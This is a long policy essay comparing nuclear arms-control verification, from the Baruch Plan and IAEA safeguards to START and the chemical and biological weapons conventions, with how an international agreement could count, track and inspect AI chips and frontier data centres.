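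American support was weak as well. Many officials thought the bomb made up for a shrinking army in Europe, and they expected the United States to be the only country with it for years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, believed the Soviet Union had neither the industry nor the high-grade uranium to catch up quickly. The first Soviet test, in August 1949, surprised most American planners. A front-runner that overestimates its lead will see little to gain from a deal, and its rival will see little reason to wait.

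Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that so many causes worked against the Baruch Plan that better diplomacy would not have saved it. Success would have required something like Stalin's death in 1945, fewer conflicts over Europe and Asia, or two sides of equal strength. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan* slightly oversimplifies when it says that the attempt failed and the arms race ensued, because the race had already begun before Baruch presented the plan.

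### Twenty-six years to the first limits

The talks dragged on until 1949. The UN dissolved its commission in 1952, and the much weaker IAEA began work in 1957, as the LessWrong essay *you need to know about the baruch plan* (2026) recounts. Meanwhile, the American and Soviet arsenals grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 10,000 in 1959. Britain tested its first bomb in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964.

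The first major treaty, a partial ban on tests, came in 1963, 17 years after Baruch's speech. The NPT took 22 years, and the first limits on superpower missiles, in the SALT I agreements of 1972, took 26. Washington and Moscow did not agree to abolish a whole class of nuclear missiles until 1987.

By the time of these agreements, the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had frightened both governments. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) quotes a retired diplomat from the NPT talks who called the crisis the trigger for serious negotiation. Satellites also let each side count the other's missile silos without sending inspectors. Most importantly, each superpower could now retaliate after a first strike, so a little cheating by one no longer endangered the other. The two sides were also nearly equal, so a treaty could set similar limits for both. In 1946 only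 the United States had bombs, so any sequence of steps favoured one side.

Zaidi and Dafoe note that the strategic value of nuclear weapons levels off once a state can be sure of retaliating, and they see no such plateau for AI. This is the part of the nuclear record that applies least well to AI. If they are right, AI rivals could remain in the conditions of 1946, before either side could be sure of retaliating, however long they race. They also list differences that make AI easier to coordinate on. Today's great powers know more about each other than Washington and Moscow did, and their interests conflict less. But Zaidi and Dafoe were writing in 2021, before the United States cut China off from advanced chips, and it is harder to be confident in that assessment now.

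The destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki did not lead the United States and the Soviet Union to agree on nuclear control. In 1946 both governments had seen the danger and still preferred to build nuclear weapons. An AI disaster may therefore not be enough to bring governments together, though many people expect that it would. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had more effect than the bombings, perhaps because by then both countries stood to lose their own cities.

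### How many states and how many warheads

In March 1963 President Kennedy said that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Four countries had them then, and nine have them today: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built a few bombs and dismantled them. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine sent the Soviet warheads left on their soil back to Russia. Brazil, Libya, South Korea and Yugoslavia, among others, gave up their programmes before building a weapon.

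By one count that Baker cites, seven states pursued nuclear weapons while they belonged to the NPT: Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, South Korea, Syria and Yugoslavia. Only North Korea succeeded, and it announced its withdrawal from the treaty several years before it had a bomb.

Limits on the superpowers' own arsenals worked much less well. The world had just under 40,000 warheads when the NPT opened for signature and about 70,000 at the peak in 1986. Few new states got the bomb in the treaty's first two decades, but the superpowers' combined stockpile kept growing because the Soviet Union added more warheads than the United States retired. The world now has about 12,000 warheads, roughly as many as in 1959. Most of the fall came after the Cold War, when both sides had political and financial reasons to cut.

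It is hard to say how much of this the treaties caused. Kennedy was giving a warning, which is a poor baseline for measuring success. Some of the countries he was worried about turned out not to want the bomb, and others relied on American protection. We also can't observe what would have happened without the NPT. Zaidi and Dafoe make a similar point about 1946. Since a single shock could have changed the outcome, they learn more from how officials reasoned at each stage than from the plan's failure. Historians also know far more about the American side of those decisions than the Soviet one.

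The United States and the Soviet Union let each other's inspectors into their most secret bases, so it is possible for hostile powers to agree to this. People designing a new scheme can also learn from the case about obstacles they might otherwise miss, such as the quarrel over who discloses first. But we can't tell from one case how likely rivals are to manage it again with a different technology.

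### What inspectors do, and how well it has worked

Baker's study is the most detailed attempt to draw lessons for AI from nuclear verification. He sorts the treaties into three families.

| Family | Main method of checking | Strongest version | Known record of that version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreements against spread | States declare their nuclear material, and IAEA inspectors check the accounts | IAEA safeguards with an "Additional Protocol" | No known major failure, but only one serious test, in Iran |
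| US–Soviet and US–Russian arms limits | Satellites, exchanges of data, and visits to declared bases | INF Treaty, START I and New START | One alleged serious breach, a Russian missile, which the United States detected |
| Test bans | Remote sensors that pick up explosions | A worldwide network of about 300 stations | Detected all six known North Korean tests |

The IAEA works much like an auditor. States report how much nuclear material they hold and where, and inspectors check these reports by counting and weighing containers, measuring their radiation and taking samples for laboratory analysis. They make quick checks of many containers to detect large removals from a few, and precise measurements of a random selection to detect small removals from many. The agency uses cameras and tamper-evident seals to monitor the material between visits. It schedules inspections from one month to a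 year apart, depending on how fast a state could turn the material into a bomb. For the most sensitive material, it aims for at least a 90 per cent chance of detecting a diversion. Critics say the agency overestimates how much material a bomb needs.

Even a false declaration is useful, because it commits a state to a detailed story that inspectors can check. When Syria was suspected of hiding a reactor, it said it had bought large amounts of the mineral barite to shield hospital radiotherapy rooms, but the shipping documents listed the purpose as acid filtration.

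Under the American-Russian treaties, each side told the other where its missiles were and hosted a fixed number of inspections a year. Many of the checks were simple, such as counting missiles and measuring them with a tape measure. During New START inspections, the hosts opened the front of a missile but laid a soft cover over the warheads, so that inspectors could count them without learning their design. Monitoring at factory gates began with the INF Treaty and eventually covered three plants, with teams of 30 foreigners living nearby.

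Baker finds that the strongest system in each family caught every serious violation that outsiders know of. This is encouraging, but the sample is small. Nobody is widely thought to have tried the worst breach of the superpower treaties, keeping far more weapons than they allowed. The United States accused Russia of breaking the INF Treaty 26 years after it took effect, and Baker admits that the timing is weak evidence of how quickly American monitoring worked. A violation that nobody discovered would not appear in the record. Baker thinks such secrets are probably rare, since a bomb meant to deter or impress has to be known about, and leaders sometimes reveal old programmes. But Israel and South Africa both kept quiet about theirs for some time.

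### What the IAEA missed in Iraq

The earlier IAEA system had a very large gap. Under the agreements that followed the NPT, inspectors checked the plants that a state declared but had almost no power to look for others. As far as Baker can establish, no state has tried to divert enough material for a bomb from a plant under these safeguards. States that cheated built secret plants instead, and inspectors did not notice the ones in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria.

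Iraq came closest to building a bomb. It ran its weapons programme in buildings next to the ones inspectors visited, and the world learned of it in 1991 only because an American-led coalition had defeated Iraq in the Gulf War.

Experts suggest several reasons why negotiators left the gap. The negotiators expected intelligence agencies to find and report secret plants, thought that few states could build a complete fuel cycle alone, and believed that governments would refuse to let inspectors go wherever they liked. Baker notes that there is little documentary evidence for these explanations. If they are right, one of the negotiators' assumptions was already false and the others soon stopped being true.

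After 1991 the IAEA started to use powers it already had, such as taking environmental samples and demanding design information earlier. It also drew up the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit a much wider range of places, and almost any location if they have grounds for suspicion, usually with a day's notice. Inspectors still depend on tips from national intelligence agencies to know where to look. More than half of the non-nuclear members of the NPT have adopted the protocol, but evaluating them is slow. In 2021 the agency was still evaluating 60 of the 132 states, and so could not yet conclude that those 60 had no undeclared nuclear activities.

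### Could inspectors do the same for AI chips?

Baker applies this history to a narrow kind of agreement, one that sets rules for training AI models on very large numbers of specialised chips and checks compliance through mechanisms built into the chips. One such mechanism would be a log of the chip's activity that shows whether anyone has tampered with it. He identifies which of the governments' objections in nuclear negotiations would also arise for chips, and asks whether some nuclear system overcame an objection at least as serious. He concentrates on secrecy, cost and law.

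On secrecy, Baker points out that nearly all states have told the IAEA where their nuclear plants are, and that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their missile bases were. States also accepted cameras and inspectors close to centrifuges whose designs were secret, because the inspectors did not need to see the designs. For AI, engineers would have to develop a secure and affordable way to check chips without exposing the models and data on them. Baker considers this the first of two essential preparations.

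The IAEA spent about $150 million on verification in 2022. Baker's rough estimate from 2023 is that chip inspections would cost about the same as nuclear ones or less, including the disruption to operators. This holds only if the rules are limited to large-scale work in data centres and nobody can get round them with ordinary consumer chips. Companies have also built a great deal since he made the estimate.

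No country has yet given international inspectors legal authority over its chips, so Baker also recommends starting early with a limited system whose powers can grow. Every strong nuclear inspection system began this way. The IAEA first covered only research reactors, then all of a state's declared nuclear plants, and finally undeclared ones. Governments once considered unannounced inspections an intolerable breach of sovereignty. The Soviet Union refused any inspections for SALT I, but accepted them for medium-range missiles in 1987 and for the long-range missiles that mattered most in 1991. Changes that a majority of IAEA members could approve came fastest, while those that each national parliament had to ratify took years longer and still do not apply everywhere.

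Baker concludes that, with both preparations, the main foreseeable difficulties of checking AI chips would be no worse than ones states have already managed. He did most of this work as a contractor for OpenAI's policy research team. He cautions that nuclear inspectors never had to find out what a piece of software was doing, and that governments currently care less about AI security than about nuclear war, so they may accept less intrusion. An advantage for AI is that far fewer suppliers make the best chips than are involved in mining and processing uranium.

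His argument is good evidence against the claim that AI is unverifiable. It is weaker as a forecast, for two reasons he does not dwell on.

An AI ceiling would differ from most nuclear control in who gets inspected. It would put inspectors inside the most valuable sites of the leading powers. IAEA inspectors mainly visit states that have promised not to have nuclear weapons, and the five nuclear powers in the NPT voluntarily opened only some of their civilian plants. The superpower missile treaties are a closer precedent, but their inspectors had the easier task of counting large metal objects.

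The other is time. IAEA safeguards took more than three decades to expand from checking research reactors to looking for secret plants, and the biggest improvement came after a war happened to reveal that inspectors had missed Iraq's weapons program, before Iraq had a bomb. AI negotiators may not have decades, and if inspectors miss a breach, the offender may have the model before anyone finds out. It still makes sense to start with a weak system, since a strong one is unlikely to appear from nothing. But the rules should let inspectors gain new powers without another round of ratification, and governments should agree in advance on what would trigger those powers.

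### Chemical and biological weapons

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares the IAEA and the START treaties with three non-nuclear precedents, two of which ban whole classes of weapon.

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and has 193 members. Its inspectorate, modelled on the IAEA, visits chemical plants, oversees the destruction of stockpiles and investigates accusations. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectorate. Members report on themselves and discuss any suspicions. The Soviet Union signed it but secretly developed biological weapons, and defectors revealed the program. The United States later rejected a proposal to add verification, partly because inspectors might see its companies' commercial secrets.

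Wasil and colleagues conclude that verification is essential. The contrast between chemical and biological weapons supports them, but verification may not explain all of it. A stockpile of chemical shells is easier to find than a few flasks of bacteria, so chemical weapons may have received inspectors because they were already easier to control. Syria also used chemical weapons after it had joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. Inspectors could establish what had happened, and other members suspended some of Syria's rights, but neither step came in time to stop the attacks.

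Of the two, the biological case looks more like AI. The same equipment can produce medicines or weapons, much of the expertise is in private firms, and the United States, which had the leading industry, had the most to lose from inspections. Its refusal suggests that commercial secrecy alone can block a verification scheme, even for weapons that almost nobody defends.

The Wassenaar Arrangement coordinates export controls on arms and dual-use goods. Its members decide by consensus, and some accuse Russia of using this rule to block updates to the control lists. An AI agreement with the same rule would fall behind the technology within a year or two.

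### Treaties after the inspectors leave

Finding a violation does not stop it. The first IAEA inspections in North Korea showed that the country had processed more plutonium than it had admitted, but diplomats then failed to stop it from getting a bomb. The IAEA can impose only weak penalties itself, such as suspending technical help or a member's privileges. For anything stronger, it has to report to the UN Security Council, whose permanent members still have the veto that Baruch wanted to remove.

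Compliance doesn't guarantee that an agreement will last. An Iranian opposition group exposed secret nuclear work in Iran in 2002. After years of sanctions, Iran agreed in 2015 to limits and to unusually close monitoring. The IAEA was reporting that Iran had kept to the terms, but the United States withdrew in 2018 because the Trump administration objected to what the deal left out, such as Iran's missiles. Iran then gradually stopped complying. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites.

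New START's failure had even less to do with verification. Wasil and colleagues describe how Russia halted inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation the following February, citing Western support for Ukraine. Both governments said they would stay within the warhead limits, but neither could inspect the other to confirm it. The treaty expired in February 2026 without a successor, leaving no agreed limit on the two largest arsenals. That spring, the NPT review conference ended without a consensus document for the third time in a row.

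The Quincy Institute, an American think tank that favours military restraint, blames the collapse of nuclear cooperation on competition among three major powers instead of two, alliances with new nuclear states, and strains in the non-proliferation system. It argues that cooperation still serves the interests of the United States, Russia and China. That may well be true, and all three have known for decades how to verify nuclear agreements.

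The Moscow Treaty of 2002, in which the United States and Russia promised to cut their deployed warheads, is a counterexample because it contained no verification of its own. American intelligence agencies doubted that they could confirm Russian compliance once an older treaty's inspections ended, but they expected Russia to comply anyway because it could not afford to keep the weapons. An agreement can do without inspectors when neither side wants to cheat. Developers would have a reason to break a ceiling on frontier AI for as long as they expect each extra model to bring them money and power.

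## How scarce AI chips and fissile material are, and who can build

Inspectors have an easier job when potential cheaters can't get the materials they need. A nuclear bomb needs a few kilograms of fissile material, which few states can produce. The nearest equivalent for AI is advanced chips, which are scarce in a different way because factories sell them by the million, but a frontier model needs an enormous number of them.

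### A few kilograms of metal

The IAEA plans its inspections around the "significant quantity", which its 2022 glossary defines as roughly the amount of material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded" (quoted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*). This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, which would fill less than half a litre, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Both figures allow for losses during processing.

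The requirement may be much smaller. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, has proposed cutting both figures to about an eighth, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA’s Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. That would mean about one kilogram of plutonium or three of uranium-235, though the finished material fits in the boot of a car under either set of figures.

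Uranium is not scarce, and many countries have ore. An IAEA table published by the American nuclear regulator, the NRC, lists ten tonnes of natural uranium as one "significant quantity", the approximate amount for which the possibility of making a bomb cannot be ruled out. The main barrier to a uranium bomb is enrichment, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics*. Several states without nuclear weapons nevertheless enrich uranium, including Brazil, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands. Civilian reprocessing of plutonium spread partly because of an unfounded fear that cheap uranium would run out, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Civilian and Military Characteristics of Plutonium* (2021).

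States that export nuclear technology coordinate their rules in the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Under its guidelines (reprinted in EDAM 2012), members should not transfer enrichment or reprocessing technology unless the buyer belongs to the NPT and fully complies with it. A state that wants this technology from members therefore has a reason to accept inspections.

### Are chips the uranium of AI?

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for treating chips this way, arguing that four properties make compute easier to control than data, algorithms or skilled people. Outsiders can detect it, because frontier training takes thousands of specialised chips in large buildings. It is excludable, because two people cannot use the same computing capacity at once and whoever holds a chip can cut a user off, whereas nobody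 can recall a published algorithm. It is quantifiable, because chips have a known speed and inspectors can count them. Finally, very few companies make the chips.

Controls on compute can also be narrow. Sastry and colleagues estimate that AI chips for data centres made up less than 1 per cent of high-end chips in 2022, and fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips. A rule covering only these chips would not affect phones or laptops.

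In an appendix, they compare AI training with uranium enrichment. Both are slow and expensive steps that turn a controllable input into something either useful or dangerous. But they point out that a chip is more like a centrifuge than like uranium, since it processes data without being used up. Enriched uranium also has far fewer uses than a capable model.

Sastry and colleagues' most serious reservation is about model weights. Someone who downloads a model's weights skips the training and the chips it required, while someone with a bomb design still needs the fissile material. They therefore want controls in place before dangerous models are widely available, rather than after a crisis, which is when many nuclear rules were made.

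Compute is harder to quantify than fissile material. Plutonium can be measured by weight, but chips differ in arithmetic speed, memory and how fast they exchange data. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, estimates that the Chinese company Huawei, using only Chinese-made memory, will produce about 1 per cent of Nvidia's output in 2028 measured by arithmetic capacity, or 3.2 per cent measured by memory bandwidth. Negotiators would have to agree on a unit and revise it as chips changed.

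### One company, one machine

The supply chain for chips is narrower than anything in the nuclear trade. Sastry and colleagues cite a count of 6 to 59 manufacturers for each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group covers, whereas only one company makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. The table shows four of the narrowest stages. Most of the figures are Epoch AI's, but TSMC's share is a 2020 figure from Sastry and colleagues, and Nvidia's comes from the bank MUFG's newsletter, *The AI Weekly* (2026).

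| Stage | Leading firms | China's own firms |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands), the only maker | Unlikely to have a machine until after 2030 |
| Leading-edge fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan), with about 90% of contract work at 10 nanometres and below; Samsung (South Korea) had the rest | SMIC fits about half as many transistors into the same area |
| High-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feeds data to the processor | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | CXMT and XMC; Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM as they can supply to Huawei |
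| Chip design | Nvidia (United States), with over 80% of the market | Huawei, with under 4% of Nvidia's computing power in 2026 |

AI chip design is becoming less concentrated. Google designs its own AI chips with the American firm Broadcom, and Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts Google's shipments in the third quarter of 2026 at the equivalent of 2 million H100s. The H100 is an Nvidia chip from 2022 that analysts use as a common unit. Nvidia's output for the whole year should be about 23 million H100 equivalents, so Google's chips added about a third as much computing power as Nvidia adds in an average quarter. But Google, Amazon, AMD and Nvidia all depend on TSMC to make their chips, so a government that wanted to count new AI chips would do better to start with TSMC's factories than with Nvidia.

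This concentration also lets countries outside the race block an agreement that relies on controlling supply. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea would all have to cooperate, and each has its own commercial interests. A war over Taiwan would remove both the most important control point and most of the world's supply.

### What one training run needs

Suppose a developer plans a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is 25 times the figure Sastry and colleagues use for GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023. An H100 can do at most 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, but in a long run it might sustain 4 × 10¹⁴, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. If the run lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, the developer needs

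5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 145,000 chips

That is about 18,000 servers, at eight chips each. Renting the chips at the 2023 price that Sastry and colleagues quote, $5.60 an hour, would cost about $1.9 billion. A buyer today would choose newer chips. By Epoch AI's conversion, one of Nvidia's recent Blackwell chips equals about 2.5 H100s, so about 58,000 would be enough. At roughly $40,000 each, they would cost $2.3 billion, not including the building, network and power supply.

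This bulk requirement gives chip controls an advantage over nuclear controls. A single theft of plutonium can supply a bomb, but a cheat who wants to train a frontier model has to obtain tens of thousands of chips, ship them and install them to work together, without anyone involved revealing the project. Small leaks of chips hardly matter. C4ADS (2026), an American research group that investigates illicit networks, found Chinese universities and research institutes buying at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million, and 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million. Together these come to well under 1 per cent of the cost of the Blackwell cluster.

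However, the chips for one run are a small share of the total. In January 2026 the world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. An inspectorate that accounted for 99 per cent of them would miss about 150,000, enough for the whole run if one cheat had them all. Nvidia now produces that much computing power in a little over two days. A cheat willing to let the run last a year would need only about 40,000 chips.

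A fixed limit on the size of training runs gets harder to enforce over time. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months, by Epoch AI's estimate, so a forbidden run of a given size takes up a shrinking share of the supply. Rivals trying to keep up with the leaders, however, need a growing share. Sastry and colleagues report that the compute used for notable models doubled about every six months between 2010 and 2023. If frontier training kept to that pace, a leading run two years later would need 16 times as much compute, or 2.3 million H100s. Chip scarcity is therefore better at keeping followers behind the leaders than at keeping everyone below a fixed limit.

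This applies only to frontier training. Sastry and colleagues estimate that perhaps a few dozen chips can run one copy of a finished model, and warn that some specialised models could be dangerous with little compute.

### Who can build one now

About a dozen companies in two countries could plausibly train a frontier model today. In the United States, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI own or rent enough chips, and Amazon and Microsoft own enough to join them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers five of the top frontier developers, including OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* counts six leading AI firms in China.

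It is less certain that each of the six Chinese companies could do the example run alone. Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. With smuggled chips included, China may have had about 2 million H100-equivalents, enough for 13 clusters of the size the run needs. But the chips are spread across many owners, and most are probably serving customers. The Chinese government could assemble a cluster that large if it chose to, though some of the companies would struggle to.

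Epoch AI estimates that since 2022 about 72 per cent of AI compute has gone to the United States and 10 per cent to China, including chips China makes itself. MUFG gives 75 and 15 per cent, with the European Union below 5. The Federal Reserve (2026) warns that its figures for Chinese clusters are lower bounds because they include only verified systems. No estimate puts a third country close to these two. The writer Poleg, using Epoch AI's data, finds that the two countries account for nearly all the compute used to train frontier models.

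Two states build frontier AI and nine have nuclear weapons, so by this count AI should be easier to coordinate on. A fairer comparison is with 1949, when only two states had nuclear weapons. Seven more followed, the last in 2006. Other rich countries could probably build frontier AI within a few years if they were willing to spend the money and the United States let them buy the chips. Germany and Japan could build nuclear weapons too, but they have promised not to, and no government has made such a promise about frontier AI.

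Each of the two governments would have to control several competing firms, which complicates the count of who can build AI. Controlling them is easier for the United States, which could reach most of the world's AI chips by regulating five American firms, all subject to its law. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent at the start of 2024. Google alone has about a quarter of all the AI compute sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world’s compute?*.

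### Smuggled chips

The United States has banned the export of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had still brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. That would be about a third of China's AI compute, and enough for four and a half of the example runs.

Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways. The first starts from alleged cases of diversion, which add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling. The second multiplies the number of black-market dealers in China by the amount each is thought to sell. The two methods give medians of 530,000 and 700,000. The combined estimate has a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because it is hard to know how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumes that reporters and prosecutors find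 between 10 and 80 per cent of it, partly by analogy with tax evasion and company fraud. An earlier estimate by the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, was about 140,000 chips for 2024 alone, also with a very wide range (CNAS, 2025).

The largest cases are more informative than the totals. US prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion of servers through a front company. Epoch AI converts this to about 141,000 H100-equivalents, almost exactly the size of the example cluster. The indictment states explicitly only that $510 million of servers reached China, and no court has ruled on the charge yet. But if it is true, one scheme moved enough chips for a frontier training run before anyone stopped it.

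Another case involved the kind of accounting that the IAEA does with plutonium. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 when it inventoried the company's equipment. Nobody has shown where the other 50,000 went, and Epoch AI allows that none may have gone to China. Trade statistics show a similar gap. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

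Smuggling on this scale shows that physical chips are not easy to keep from a determined buyer. It is weaker evidence about how well a treaty would work, because selling these chips is legal in China and American officials have been trying to stop the trade without China's help. Under an agreement that both governments wanted, China would have to ban the trade too, and buyers would have to declare what they had. The discrepancies also show that simple bookkeeping can reveal large diversions, although it revealed these too late to get the chips back.

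Fortune (2026) reports nearly $420 million in US penalties and forfeitures over 12 months for smuggling chip technology to China. Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking equipment, agreed to pay $252 million for shipping $126 million worth of it through a Korean subsidiary. Cadence, which makes chip-design software, admitted that employees had passed technology to a Chinese university that US officials believe builds supercomputers for simulating nuclear explosions. Both were established American companies with a lot to lose, so an agreement could not assume that domestic firms would comply.

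### Chinese chips and rented chips

China could also escape the shortage by making its own chips. Huawei made about 800,000 AI chips in 2025, and Epoch AI expects it to make 1.5 million in 2026, against 5.9 million from Nvidia. Huawei's chips are also much weaker, so its 2026 output would equal only 880,000 H100s. A shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits its production. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign HBM before American controls tightened in December 2024, but those should run out this year. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's 2026 chips will have Chinese-made HBM. Each has roughly half the computing power of an H100, so together they would provide slightly less than the example cluster.

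Software is another obstacle. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's chips, it never completed a training run, even with help from engineers Huawei sent, and it went back to Nvidia's chips.

The gap should remain large until at least 2030. Under optimistic assumptions, Epoch AI thinks Huawei could produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, less than a fifth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to produce in 2028. The consultancy Futurum's *Escape Velocity* expects China to become independent in AI chips sooner, in 2027 or 2028, and points out that Huawei's quarterly revenue from AI chips rose from $340 million in late 2023 to $4.73 billion in late 2025. But many of the chips behind that growth contained processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea, so the revenue figures overstate Huawei's independence.

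China could matter to an agreement without matching Nvidia, though, just as North Korea is a nuclear power with a far smaller arsenal than the United States. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1 million H100-equivalents a year by 2028 using only Chinese memory, enough for seven runs of the example's size. By then, a ceiling at that size could not rely on denying China foreign chips. It would need China's consent and some way to check what China's chips were doing.

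Chinese developers can also use the best American chips without importing them. According to Epoch AI, American rules generally allow Chinese customers to rent chips in data centres outside China, with some restrictions on who they are and what they do. There is no equivalent remote access to uranium enrichment. But a company that rents out chips can monitor customers' usage and cut it off, so it keeps more control than a seller does. Sastry and colleagues suggest requiring cloud companies to identify customers who rent very large amounts of computing power, much as banks identify theirs. Most frontier developers don't own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, so such a rule would cover a lot of frontier AI development.

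### Do export controls keep chips scarce?

People disagree about whether American export controls preserve this concentration or give China a reason to end it. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a response to a government decision to loosen the controls, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations argues that they should stay because Huawei cannot catch up. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* finds that the controls on chipmaking equipment make large-scale production more expensive for China. But Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that controls alone will not stop China from developing advanced AI, and Sastry and colleagues warn that the controls encourage a supply chain with no American parts.

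Both effects are visible. SMIC still has to use older lithography machines, and Huawei is short of memory. But CXMT is on course to increase the wafers it uses for HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. Every Chinese developer that has to use Huawei's chips also helps Huawei find and fix faults in its software. The Institute for Progress reports that Chinese regulators, ostensibly to help domestic chipmakers, have even banned purchases of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China. The controls are not the only cause of this push, because China wanted its own chip industry long before 2022. The controls probably preserve the concentration for the rest of this decade and make it less likely to last beyond that.

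The United States has not held to one policy either. In December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would let Nvidia sell China the H200, a more powerful chip than any it had approved before. The chips must first pass through an American testing laboratory so that the government can collect a 25 per cent tariff. Some researchers estimate that China could buy just under a million of them, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). Those chips would provide more computing power than Huawei will produce this year. The paper also says that American officials probably could not check how buyers used them.

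The Nuclear Suppliers Group uses scarcity better than the United States does, because its rules give buyers something in return for restraint. The United States has withheld chips to slow China down and sold them to raise money, but has not offered them in return for inspections or limits on training. China would value such an offer most while it still can't make enough chips of its own, which will be the case for only a few more years according to Epoch AI's figures.

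## How visible data centres and nuclear plants are

Counting chips at the factory does not help inspectors locate chips that buyers already own or that smugglers have moved, so inspectors would have to find those wherever they are running. A large cluster's building, power lines and cooling equipment are visible from above. Researchers already use public records and commercial satellite images to find such sites, and their results are the best public evidence on whether a state could hide one.

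### Finding data centres from above

Epoch AI's public list included 96 AI data centres in late November 2026. Their computing equipment can draw 15.1 gigawatts in total, more than New York City's peak demand of 11 gigawatts.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its researchers find and measure data centres, often starting from a tip such as a company announcement or a news article. After the New York Times alerted them to Amazon data centres in Mississippi, they searched images of Madison County, found a large area of freshly cleared land, and recognised the buildings because they resembled an Amazon site in Indiana. Unlike a warehouse, a modern AI data centre has rows of fans or cooling towers, lines of backup generators and an electrical substation. In the United States, building and air-quality permits often provide the remaining details.

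Epoch AI estimates a site's power by counting its cooling units and measuring their fans. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so cooling capacity indicates how much they can draw. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and estimated 210.5 megawatts of cooling. A calculation from the water flow listed in a permit gives almost the same figure. Epoch AI estimates that its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 per cent of the time. Misidentified equipment can cause bigger errors. The researchers first put a Microsoft building in Wisconsin at an implausible 1.5 gigawatts because they had mistaken its air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Chip numbers are less certain than power, since Epoch AI usually has to infer the type of chip from what the owner has been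 buying.

The table shows the four most powerful sites and all of Google's Omaha site, for which Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* gives figures from September. The last column compares each site with the example run, which needs about 145,000 H100s for 100 days.

| Site | Owner | Power of computing equipment | H100-equivalents | Example runs at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 5.6 |
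| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | 946 MW | 1,112,000 | 7.7 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 7.0 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 | 5.3 |
| Omaha, Nebraska | Google | 237 MW | 199,000 | 1.4 |

Epoch AI estimates that its list of data centres covers 45 per cent of the world's AI compute, with a 90 per cent range of 30 to 78. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how inspectors could enforce an AI agreement, reports that an earlier version covered 15 per cent. A government could probably find much more than 45 per cent, because Epoch AI is a small organisation that concentrates on large sites and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024. But Epoch AI also relies on announcements and permits, which anyone hiding a data centre would not publish, and most of the sites it lists are in the United States. It has begun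 to look at China as well, and its *AI data centers* lists a November report on a Huawei site at Horinger.

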